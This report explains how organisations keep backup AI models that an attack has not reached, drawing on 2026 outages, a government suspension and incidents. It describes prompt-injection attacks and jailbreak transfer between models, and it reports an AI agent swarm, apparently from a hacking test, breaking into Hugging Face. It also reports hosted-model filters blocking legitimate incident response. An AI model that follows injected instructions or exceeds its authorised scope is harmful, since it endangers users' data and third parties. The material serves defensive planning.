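# Keeping a backup AI model that an attack has not reached: model diversity for organisations that deploy AI

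## What a backup model is and what it protects against

A backup model is a second AI model that an organisation prepares in advance to take over a task when the primary model, which normally does it, fails. For example, an insurer might use one large language model (a system that reads and writes text) to sort incoming mail, summarise claims and draft replies. One outage then stops all three jobs, and one successful attack can corrupt all three. A second model helps only if the same event does not disable it too. This is harder to ensure than it looks, because two models inside one organisation often read the same mail, use the same passwords and run on the same software.

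### The parts of a deployment

The model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, produced by training. The supplier is the company that provides the model and often also runs it. The organisation may also have a gateway, which is software that receives every request from the organisation's own programs and sends it to a chosen model. The insurer's gateway might send claims to one model and marketing copy to a cheaper one.

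Instructions, tools, stored memory and retrieved documents also shape what the model does. Developers write the instructions, such as "summarise each claim in five lines", and the software sends them with every request. Tools are programs the model can call, for instance to send an email or search a database. Stored memory consists of notes the system saves in one session and loads in a later one. Retrieved documents are files the software looks up and adds to the request, such as the policy that a customer's letter mentions. A system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps is usually called an agent.

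An attacker can work through any of these parts. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. In it, MITRE advises anyone testing an AI system to examine the memory, tools, retrieval systems, permissions and software dependencies as well as the model. The catalogue includes an incident from September 2025 in which an attacker published a tool that let AI agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, and imitated the company's name. The early versions were harmless, but once the tool had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that sent a hidden copy of every email to the attacker's own address. An organisation that had switched to a different model but kept the tool would have continued to leak its email.

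The vocabulary of the subject comes partly from reliability engineering and partly from AI security.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | A model that its supplier or a cloud company runs and that customers use over the internet | Anthropic's Claude |
| Open-weight model | A model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines | Meta's Llama models |
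| Failover | Moving a task from the primary model to the backup | During an outage the gateway sends claims to another supplier's model |
| Common-cause failure | The failure of several components from one shared cause | Two models stop because both run in the same data centre |
| Model diversity | Using models that differ in ways that make them fail on different inputs or for different causes | One model misreads a doctored invoice and the other reads it correctly |
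| Prompt injection | Text that an attacker places in material a model reads, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions | White lettering in a PDF tells the model to approve the claim |
| Transfer | The success of an attack against a model other than the one the attacker built it for | An email written to fool one supplier's model also fools a competitor's |
| Distillation | Training one model on the outputs of another | A start-up trains a small model on answers from a large one |
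| Backdoor | Behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when a trigger is present | A coding model writes unsafe code whenever it meets a certain phrase |
| Coincident-failure ratio | How often two models fail on the same input, divided by how often they would if their failures were independent | Two models each fail on 10% of inputs, so independent failures would coincide on 1%. If they coincide on 4%, the ratio is 4 |

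### Unexposed backups and resistant backups

Suppose an attacker sends the insurer an email instructing any AI system that reads it to forward last month's claims to an outside address and then delete the email. The mail assistant's software passes the email to the model in the same stream of text as the developers' instructions. The model treats the attacker's text as another instruction and forwards the claims. Staff notice, disconnect the primary model and switch to a backup from a different supplier.

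At that moment the backup is unexposed, meaning that the attack has not reached it and that it shares none of the inputs, credentials, software or suppliers through which the attack spreads. Then somebody connects it to the inbox, which contains a second copy of the email. The backup is now exposed, and the outcome depends on whether it is resistant, meaning able to withstand this attack. It may ignore the line or forward the claims as the primary did.

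Lack of exposure is easy to mistake for resistance, because a backup that nobody has attacked has a clean record whether or not it would withstand an attack. An organisation checks exposure by tracing which mailboxes, accounts, software packages and companies the two models have in common. To check resistance, it has to run the attack, or something close to it, against the backup. Exposure can change in a minute, when someone connects a data source, while resistance changes when someone alters the model, its safeguards or the attack.

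In the catalogue's cases, resistance varies from one attack to another. In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a PDF file and got Anthropic's Claude, which was operating a computer for a user, to run a command that deleted the user's files. In June 2025 Check Point Research found malware containing an instruction for AI-based malware scanners to report that they had found nothing. The instruction failed on every model Check Point tried. Neither case includes a success rate, and newer models have since replaced the ones involved. The cases still show that a model's resistance is to a particular attack, and that withstanding one attack does not establish how the model will do against the next.

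Stored memory can expose a backup to an attack before the backup reads any new messages. In February 2026 MITRE recorded another HiddenLayer demonstration, against OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people run on their own devices. A web page caused the assistant to run a script that wrote the attacker's instructions into text the assistant would load at the start of later sessions. An organisation that copied that text to a backup to keep its working context would also copy the attack.

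### Loss of availability, loss of integrity, and refusal

Loss of availability means that the organisation cannot get answers from the model. The supplier may have an outage or close the customer's account, or an attacker may make the service hang. MITRE describes such an attack on MathGPT, an application that had OpenAI's GPT-3 write short programs to solve mathematics problems and then ran them. An attacker typed an instruction to compute forever. The model wrote a program that would never finish, the application ran it, and the service hung until the server restarted.

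People notice this kind of loss quickly, and a fairly simple backup is sometimes enough. Myerson, in *Why machine learning models require a failover plan*, recommends running the primary and standby models in separate network regions, so that a cloud outage in one leaves the other working. That is sound advice for outages, but Myerson also lists attackers among the main causes of failure, and separate regions do little against an attack that works through the input. A standby that is a copy of the primary will tend to give the same wrong answer to the same hostile text.

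Loss of integrity means that the model keeps answering, but its answers are wrong or serve the attacker. MITRE warns that business processes can look fine after an attacker has altered them, so there may be no alarm to prompt a switch to the backup. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, is an old and very visible example. In March 2016 a group of users fed it abusive language until it repeated such language to others, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of launch. Withdrawing a corrupted model turns a loss of integrity into a loss of availability. A backup can then take over, but it cannot undo what the primary model did before anyone noticed, or recover data that an attacker has already stolen.

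A model can also refuse a particular job while the service is running and its other answers are good. Suppliers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, and these safeguards can block legitimate work that looks dangerous, especially investigating an attack. The model-sharing company Hugging Face ran into this problem during a break-in, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure. Ordinary uptime monitoring does not detect refusals because the service is still running. A second hosted model with similar rules may well refuse the same request.

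### Where the idea comes from

The security argument is older than language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned about the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which by their figures made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They pointed to Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) that spread fast because nearly all machines had the same flaws.

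Spare copies protect well against random faults, such as a failed disk, because a random fault in one copy seldom strikes the other. They protect very little against an attack that can reach every copy and exploit the same flaw in each. For that, an organisation needs components of different kinds, much as a farmer who plants several crops does not lose them all to one blight. A second instance of the same AI model is only a spare copy, so the organisation needs a backup model with different weaknesses.

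The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the work, was not neutral, because it had already campaigned against Microsoft's market power. People disputed from the start whether software monocultures existed at all, and Geer debated the question with Dave Aucsmith in a security journal that same year (Geer, *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, 2003). The point about redundancy still holds without the case against Microsoft. Microsoft itself later moved some way towards diversity. In March 2006 it announced that it would add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista to make it more resilient to worms and viruses, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

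In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a related worry that doesn't depend on an attack. They imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither firm can see the candidates' true worth, so each relies on a ranking that contains errors. A firm can make its own ranking or use an algorithm's more accurate one, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

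Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy, better than the firms' own, at which each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, and yet the two hires together are worth less than if both had ranked for themselves. The reason lies with the firm that hires second. Call the first firm's list σ, and let π be an independent list of equal accuracy. What the second firm gains on average by using π instead of sharing σ is

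E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the first and second candidates in π, σ₁ is the value of the first candidate in σ, and the last factor is 1 when the lists disagree about the top candidate and 0 when they agree. So a firm prefers to stay independent at equal accuracy, and prefers the algorithm if it is accurate enough. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent. Adopting the algorithm at that point gains the firm nothing, but when it hires first it tends to leave a weaker choice for its rival. Just above that point, both firms adopt the algorithm and both end up worse off.

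For a single organisation choosing a backup, the useful part of the formula is its last factor, which reflects that an independent second opinion helps only when it differs from the first. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show how organisations that each choose the best tool can all end up with the same one. How much harm this does in normal conditions is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare", but it leaves open whether the same is true in other models. The case for a backup model therefore rests mainly on the older argument about shared flaws.

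That argument also appears in practical guidance. Defence AML.M0006 in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue recommends using several different models, partly so that an organisation loses little performance if someone finds a security flaw in a tool for one model or model family. The entry used to be called "Use Ensemble Methods", and a third-party copy, PromptRiskDB's *Model*, still has that title. MITRE revised the entry on 31 July 2026. It is now called "Predictive AI Ensembles" and covers only predictive AI, meaning models that classify or score things, such as spam filters.

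In an ensemble, all the models process every input, and the system combines their predictions so that an input that fools one model does not decide the result. This is not quite a backup, because every model is exposed to every attack, and the protection comes entirely from the models' resistance and the differences between them. A backup that stays disconnected until someone needs it can also be protected by not having been exposed to the attack. None of the 37 defences in the July 2026 release is a standby model of this kind for systems that generate text or act as agents, so an organisation that wants one has to work from the general principle.

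In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) apply the 2003 worry to current models. They argue that models from different companies can share weaknesses because their makers use overlapping data, similar designs and, increasingly, distillation from the same few large models. They propose measuring diversity by counting the fewest distinct hostile inputs that together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, then dividing by the size of the group. When the chosen share is the whole group, ten models score 1 if each needs its own input. They score 0.1 if one input defeats them all, in which case an organisation using all ten is no better protected against that input than if it used only one.

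## Incidents in which organisations lost the model they relied on

In the best publicly documented incidents of 2026, organisations lost their models because safety filters blocked the work, a government restricted a model, a supplier decided to end a contract, or login systems broke down. The argument about shared flaws concerns a different case, in which one hostile input defeats several models. The right backup differed between incidents, and an older model from the same supplier was enough in one and probably useless in another.

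### Refusals during an investigation: Hugging Face, July 2026

Over a weekend in July 2026, an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes datasets, and from there the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July. By then it had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

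A system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, and the log of its actions held more than 17,000 events. The responders had to use this log to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, find traces to search for on other machines, and separate real damage from decoys. They wanted AI agents to read the log. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts had already helped to flag the break-in.

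The team first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, the most capable ones available, through their suppliers' commercial interfaces. This required sending large amounts of real attack material: commands, code that exploits software flaws, and traces of the servers that directed the attack. The suppliers' filters blocked these requests. In Hugging Face's view, the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

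Hugging Face did not name the suppliers, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic's own filters work. Small AI systems called classifiers examine users' requests and the model's answers, and block anything that looks like harmful cyber work. Anthropic also sets them to block ambiguous requests, such as a request to find security flaws, which could come from a defender. They block some requests that are probably harmless as well, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Such a filter would classify a log full of working attack code as harmful even if the sender had honest intentions.

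The team then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would usually take without AI. This does not show how GLM-5.2 would have compared with the hosted models that refused. Hugging Face gives no error rate for the results and does not say how much time it lost on blocked requests. Still, the switch gave the team the speed it had hoped to get from AI, and it kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

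A second hosted supplier would probably not have been enough here, because the team tried more than one hosted model before giving up on them. The team ran GLM-5.2 itself, so its requests did not pass through a supplier's filter. A self-run model can still refuse requests because of its training, but GLM-5.2 did the work.

The arrangement had two risks. An attacker partly controls the text in the log of an attack, so a model that reads the log is exposed to prompt injection. Attackers do write text aimed at AI models, and the malware that Check Point found in 2025 contained a message to AI scanners. The intruder had also been inside several of the company's clusters, so a model on the company's machines was safe only if the intruder had not reached those machines. Hugging Face does not describe how it kept the model separate from the compromised machines, although it did rebuild those machines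 and replace the affected credentials.

When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know which model had powered the attack, but thought it might have been a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attack had probably come from a swarm of its own agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gave the details in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI sells hosted frontier models, and filters on models of this kind were holding up Hugging Face's investigation. It is not public whether OpenAI's models were among those that refused.

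Hugging Face therefore advises keeping a vetted, self-run model ready, both to avoid a lockout and to keep sensitive data in house. The company distributes open-weight models, so it stands to gain from this advice, but its own experience supports the advice. A model as large as GLM-5.2 needs expensive machines. A reader asked under the post whether the much smaller Qwen 3.6 27B would be good enough for a firm without such machines, but Hugging Face reports a result only for GLM-5.2.

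Hugging Face also wrote that it was passing its feedback on to the suppliers, and that its experience is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. That seems right, because a filter that let through anyone who claimed to be a responder would let attackers through too. A supplier can avoid this problem by checking in advance who its users are. Anthropic did something like this in June 2026 with Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards that it released only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. A responder with such access might not have met the refusals that Hugging Face met. But access that depends on a supplier's permission can also end suddenly, and Mythos 5 was switched off within three days of its release.

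### A government order: Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model with strong safeguards for general use. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

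The suspension of Fable 5 lasted about 18 days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds the suspension down to two weeks, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) rounds it up to about three. Some customers waited longer. On 30 June Anthropic could promise those who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud only that access would return as quickly as possible. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back a little earlier, after the government gave its approval on 26 June.

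Anthropic's statement described the order as an export control directive that cited national security authorities, but did not name a statute. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), notes that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The firm calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export controls can also apply within the United States, for example to an office with one Canadian employee, because the law may treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology as an export.

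The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to play the finding down, but its statement is specific enough for others to check.

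Customers who lost Fable 5 could easily find a backup, because Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. They could move to Opus 4.8 under the same account and contract. Mythos 5 would have been a bad choice, because it had the same underlying model and was subject to the same order. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have rebuilt their work around it, which limited the damage. Greenberg Traurig identifies one exception, software that automatically adopts a supplier's latest model. An organisation using such software could have moved to Fable 5 on the Tuesday without deciding to, then lost it on the Friday.

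A customer could also have moved to another supplier, which protects against an order to one company but less well against a change in government policy. Sobhan reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic argued that no supplier can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and that applying the order's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. If that is even partly true, the newest models of two American suppliers can become unavailable for the same reason. An older model is less exposed to this risk, as Opus 4.8 was. An open-weight model already on the organisation's own machines is also less exposed because a supplier cannot switch it off, although a government could still outlaw its use.

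The lawyers' advice to customers shows that much of the work of switching lies outside the model. They suggest checking model names, aliases (alternative names that point to a model), routing rules and fallback settings, because any of these might still send requests to a suspended model. Without such a check, a company that had made Fable 5 its backup would have discovered the problem only when its primary model failed. The lawyers also warn that customer contracts, data-handling rules, validation procedures or sector regulations may require a review before the substitute takes over. They recommend recording when access stopped and which model replaced the suspended one.

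Fable 5 came back with a new Anthropic classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. This supplier-run failover helps continuity, but an organisation that had tested its work only on Fable 5 could now get some answers from a different model.

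### A supplier's decision: OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026

Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, offers its users models from several suppliers. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor. The proposed date, 12 November 2026, has not yet arrived. The notice of 76 days is the longest the contract allows, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), whereas Anthropic's customers had no notice.

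The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI says it decided to cancel because it cannot be confident that SpaceX will keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It points to contracts that Twitter broke after Elon Musk bought it, and to testimony in which, OpenAI says, Musk admitted that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also competes with Cursor through its own coding tool, Codex, and with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models. The research firm IDC, in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), reads the decision as a competitive move that strengthens Codex. Neither explanation depends on anything the customer did, so a customer planning for continuity need not decide between them.

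Cursor's users will keep the program. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) that Grok 4.5 is available on every Cursor plan. IDC says developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own API keys, which are credentials for an account held directly with OpenAI. A development team with such an account could keep the same model in the same program. But Cursor's contract does not cover future OpenAI models, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

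The case matters most for an organisation that relies on one intermediary for its choice of models. A team might have picked Cursor partly because it offered models from several suppliers, and counted OpenAI's model as its backup. The team had no contract with OpenAI, so a change in Cursor's ownership was enough to remove the backup, while the primary model kept working and no alert went off. The long notice gives such a team time to open its own account or test a replacement.

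### Outages at one supplier

On 2 June 2026 Claude failed across its chat website, developer console, programming interface and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) puts the start of the investigation at 06:04 UTC. A timeline copied by a monitoring service, Pingoru's *Elevated errors on multiple models* (2026), runs to 11:49 UTC, about 5 hours and 45 minutes later. That was from just after eight in the morning until nearly two in the afternoon in Berlin, and night and early morning in New York.

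Anthropic identified the problem within 35 minutes but took another four hours to fix it, and the timeline gives no cause. An organisation that put off switching because the supplier had found the fault would have faced disruption all morning. Some work probably got through, since "elevated errors" means that more requests than usual fail. A model from another supplier was a safer backup than an older Claude model, because the fault hit several models and the programming interface itself. An older Claude model was a much surer backup ten days later, when the government restricted Fable 5.

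Later the same day, Pacific time, OpenAI also had an outage. A settings change made an internal service repeatedly open connections to a shared system until it used up the system's capacity. OpenAI reports slow responses for some API customers and failed logins in ChatGPT. Codex rejected requests with a standard error code that normally means the customer has sent too many. Software that interpreted the code that way would have slowed down and retried, when it should have switched to another model. The outage began about 17 hours after Claude had recovered, so the two did not overlap, but a company that had moved from Claude to OpenAI in the morning and stayed there would have lost its model twice in two days.

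OpenAI then had four outages in one week of July, with different causes.

| Date | Time (Pacific) | What failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | 7:08 to 8:05 a.m. | Conversations in ChatGPT and some Codex requests | Cloud maintenance cut the capacity of an internal service in one region |
| 21 July | 11:18 to 11:40 a.m. and 3:00 to 3:10 p.m. | New logins | An infrastructure company carried out unintended maintenance on a database |
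| 23 July | 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. | ChatGPT, Codex, the programming interface and work with files | Network maintenance went wrong at an infrastructure company |
| 25 July | 1:59 to 2:50 a.m. and 4:24 to 4:58 a.m. | Logins, conversations and image generation | An update to the settings was incompatible with an internal service |

OpenAI did not report a fault in a model in any of the four incidents. OpenAI (2026) explains that engineers ended the 19 July incident by sending traffic away from the affected region, which supports Myerson's advice to keep a standby in a separate region, at least for this kind of fault. On 21 July people who had already signed in could carry on, and OpenAI (2026) says that programs using the interface directly were not much affected. The insurer's mail-sorting software might have worked normally that day while its staff could not log in to ChatGPT, in which case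 a backup would have helped the staff but the software would not have needed one.

The failure of 23 July came in two waves. Service had recovered by 11:16 a.m., but then the infrastructure company's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic disrupted the network again. Service did not fully recover until 2:26 p.m. (OpenAI, 2026). A customer who switched back to OpenAI after the first recovery would have had to switch away again. The settings error two days later also caused two waves of disruption, about an hour and a half apart (OpenAI, 2026).

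### Outages at several suppliers at once

On 20 April 2026, ChatGPT users in South America, India and Europe got errors and were unexpectedly asked to log in again. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to the part of its system that checks whether a request is authorised. A brief disruption elsewhere left that part without enough spare capacity. Retries of failed requests then added to the load and kept the system from recovering. The outage lasted from about 7:18 to 9:00 a.m. Pacific time.

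News reports that day described a wider outage. Moorhouse, in *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026), wrote that all the major AI programs were suffering outages, including Claude, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. That claim was based on Downdetector, a website that collects complaints from users. Complaints are good evidence that people were having trouble, but weaker evidence of which service was at fault, because a person whose usual tool has stopped may blame the wrong company. OpenAI's explanation concerns only its own systems. There is therefore little evidence for the claim that the outages on 20 April shared a cause, and even the extent of the other outages is uncertain.

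The overlap on 3 September 2026 is much better documented because three suppliers acknowledged problems. Most of the times below come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. The time the Claude outage ended comes from a copy of Claude's status record in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

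| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Service recovered (UTC) | Supplier's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue", with no outside company named |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | By 17:07 | A routing error |

From 14:43 to 16:16, all three had problems at the same time. Duke University's technology office had already confirmed a problem with OpenAI's services. At 11:29 a.m. local time, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) added that Claude was having performance problems too. It reported Claude restored at 12:34 and OpenAI apparently restored at 13:04. So for about an hour, members of the university who switched from ChatGPT to Claude could not rely on either.

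The Claude and Grok outages may have had the same cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* quotes the company behind Grok, now called SpaceXAI, as apologising to the partners that use its Memphis computers. The company did not name them, but Anthropic is a large customer. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, the company's Memphis data centres, according to the prospectus for SpaceX's share offering, quoted in Willison (2026). An outage there could plausibly have taken down part of Claude, though Anthropic has not said that it did. Claude's errors were recorded as starting a few minutes before Grok's, but suppliers often notice a fault some time after it begins, so the recorded times do not show whether the outages were linked.

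Less evidence connects OpenAI's outage with the other two. An early report, Rigsby's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*, raised the possibility of a link to problems at Microsoft's Azure cloud. CircleID found no broad incident on Azure's public dashboard, and says that Amazon's cloud and the network company Cloudflare had reported no major trouble either. A routing error inside OpenAI would be a separate fault. Reports of a fourth outage, at Google's Gemini, are based on user complaints, and Google's cloud status history shows no such event that day. On the public evidence, a shared cause for Claude and Grok is plausible but unconfirmed, and a shared cause for all three is only a suspicion.

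An overlap of an hour and a half would be surprising as pure coincidence, though a simple calculation may overstate how surprising. Suppose that each of two suppliers is down for three hours in a month of 720 hours, and that their failures are independent. Each is then down 0.42 percent of the time, and both are down together for 0.0042 × 0.0042 × 720 hours, or about 45 seconds a month. At that rate, an hour and a half of overlap would take ten years to build up on average. But the calculation assumes that outages are equally likely at any hour, and they may not be. Of the seven OpenAI outages described here, four began between 7 and 8 a.m. Pacific time, when offices in Europe and on the American east coast are both open. One of those four fell on a Sunday, and seven outages are too few to prove a pattern. Still, heavy demand or maintenance at the same time of day could make unrelated suppliers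 fail together more often than the calculation predicts.

An organisation that had only Claude and Grok, or only Claude and ChatGPT, lost both for part of that morning, whatever the cause. As CircleID points out, separate failures that overlap can be as bad as a shared one for organisations that plan to switch among a few outside suppliers. A model on the organisation's own machines would have kept working if nothing around it depended on the failed services. Gemini might also have kept working, since there is little evidence that it failed.

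The suppliers' records also suggest that some users were less badly hit than the headlines implied. Anthropic's status entry lists its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, as affected, and Rigsby adds some older versions of Fable, Mythos and Opus. An organisation with a smaller Claude model in reserve may therefore have been able to use it. OpenAI lists ChatGPT and Codex as the affected products, so companies that called its models from their own software may have had little trouble. However, some people who controlled Codex remotely had to pair their phones with it again after the service recovered.

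### Attacks on the model itself

Among these cases, only the Fable 5 suspension began with an attack on a model's own defences. Researchers found the bypass, the customers' work was never corrupted, and the model became unavailable because of the government's order. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked its servers, and the filters on hosted models then stopped the company from using them. Where suppliers explained their outages, they described faults and botched maintenance. Anthropic gave no cause for the failure of 2 June.

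No organisation in these incidents escaped a successful attack on its model by moving the work to another one. The suspension gives a hint of how such a move might go, because Anthropic's tests found that other models would identify the same vulnerabilities, and according to Anthropic they did so without any bypass. A customer worried about that behaviour would have gained nothing by switching to them. But this is one narrow behaviour, which Anthropic regards as routine defensive work, and it is weak evidence about attacks that make a model leak data or obey a stranger. The evidence on those attacks comes from experiments in which researchers build an attack for one model and try it on others.

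## How one attack can work against many models

An attack that defeats the primary model may also defeat the backup, even if a different company made it. The same hostile text may work on both models, both may have learned from the same poisoned documents, or one may have inherited a weakness from the other. In the simplest case, the backup is a copy of the primary.

### Copies of one model

A language model uses its parameters and the text it receives to calculate how likely each possible next word is. Two copies of a model have the same parameters, so they calculate the same probabilities from the same text. An email that can make the insurer's primary model forward claims to a stranger is therefore just as effective against a second copy of that model in another data centre.

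The attack may still fail on a particular try, because most software picks each word partly at random. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If an attack works half the time, a spare copy of the model has an even chance of surviving one hostile email and may look resistant. But an attacker who sends five has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent, of getting through at least once.

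Different products can also contain the same model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote in joint guidance that AI agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language model at their core. The insurer might buy a mail assistant from one company and a claims assistant from another, and find that both run on Claude. Both products would then have the same underlying weakness, though an attack on one might need some changes to work on the other because each product adds its own instructions and tools.

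### Hostile text that transfers between models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trace the discovery that attacks can transfer between models to work on neural networks by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that attacks can also transfer between language models trained to refuse harmful requests. They added a string of text to the end of a request, and a string that worked on one model could work on others.

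*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) provides newer evidence from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models and did realistic jobs in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every harmful behaviour the organisers had chosen. Attacks hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat.

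The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models came close to 100 percent. The attacks also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, even though neither had been in the competition.

Related models had similar weaknesses. Attacks transferred especially well between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The organisers also tracked one attack text that participants could reuse with almost no changes. It worked on 58 percent of behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. It worked on 33 percent each with Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This is one example, chosen because it transfers well, but it shows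 that switching to another developer's model can reduce the damage without fully preventing it.

Gray Swan held a successor competition in late 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues published the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, all by hiding text in material the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

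To measure transfer, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first succeeded against.

| Model the attacks had already beaten | How often they worked on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44–81%, depending on the model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69%, depending on the model |
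| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Suppose the insurer used Claude Opus 4.5 as its primary and Qwen3 VL as its backup. Few attacks would have succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but those that did would probably have had a good chance against Qwen3 VL. If the roles were reversed, far more attacks would have succeeded against the primary, but in this test none of them worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Both arrangements use the same two companies' models, so counting suppliers would not reveal the difference.

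Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that many models share this weakness. Attacks on weaker models can rely on cruder tricks that stronger models resist. Another possible explanation is that only the most skilled participants could beat Opus 4.5, and their attacks would have worked against any model. The competition's results don't show which explanation is right, but an organisation would face the same problem either way.

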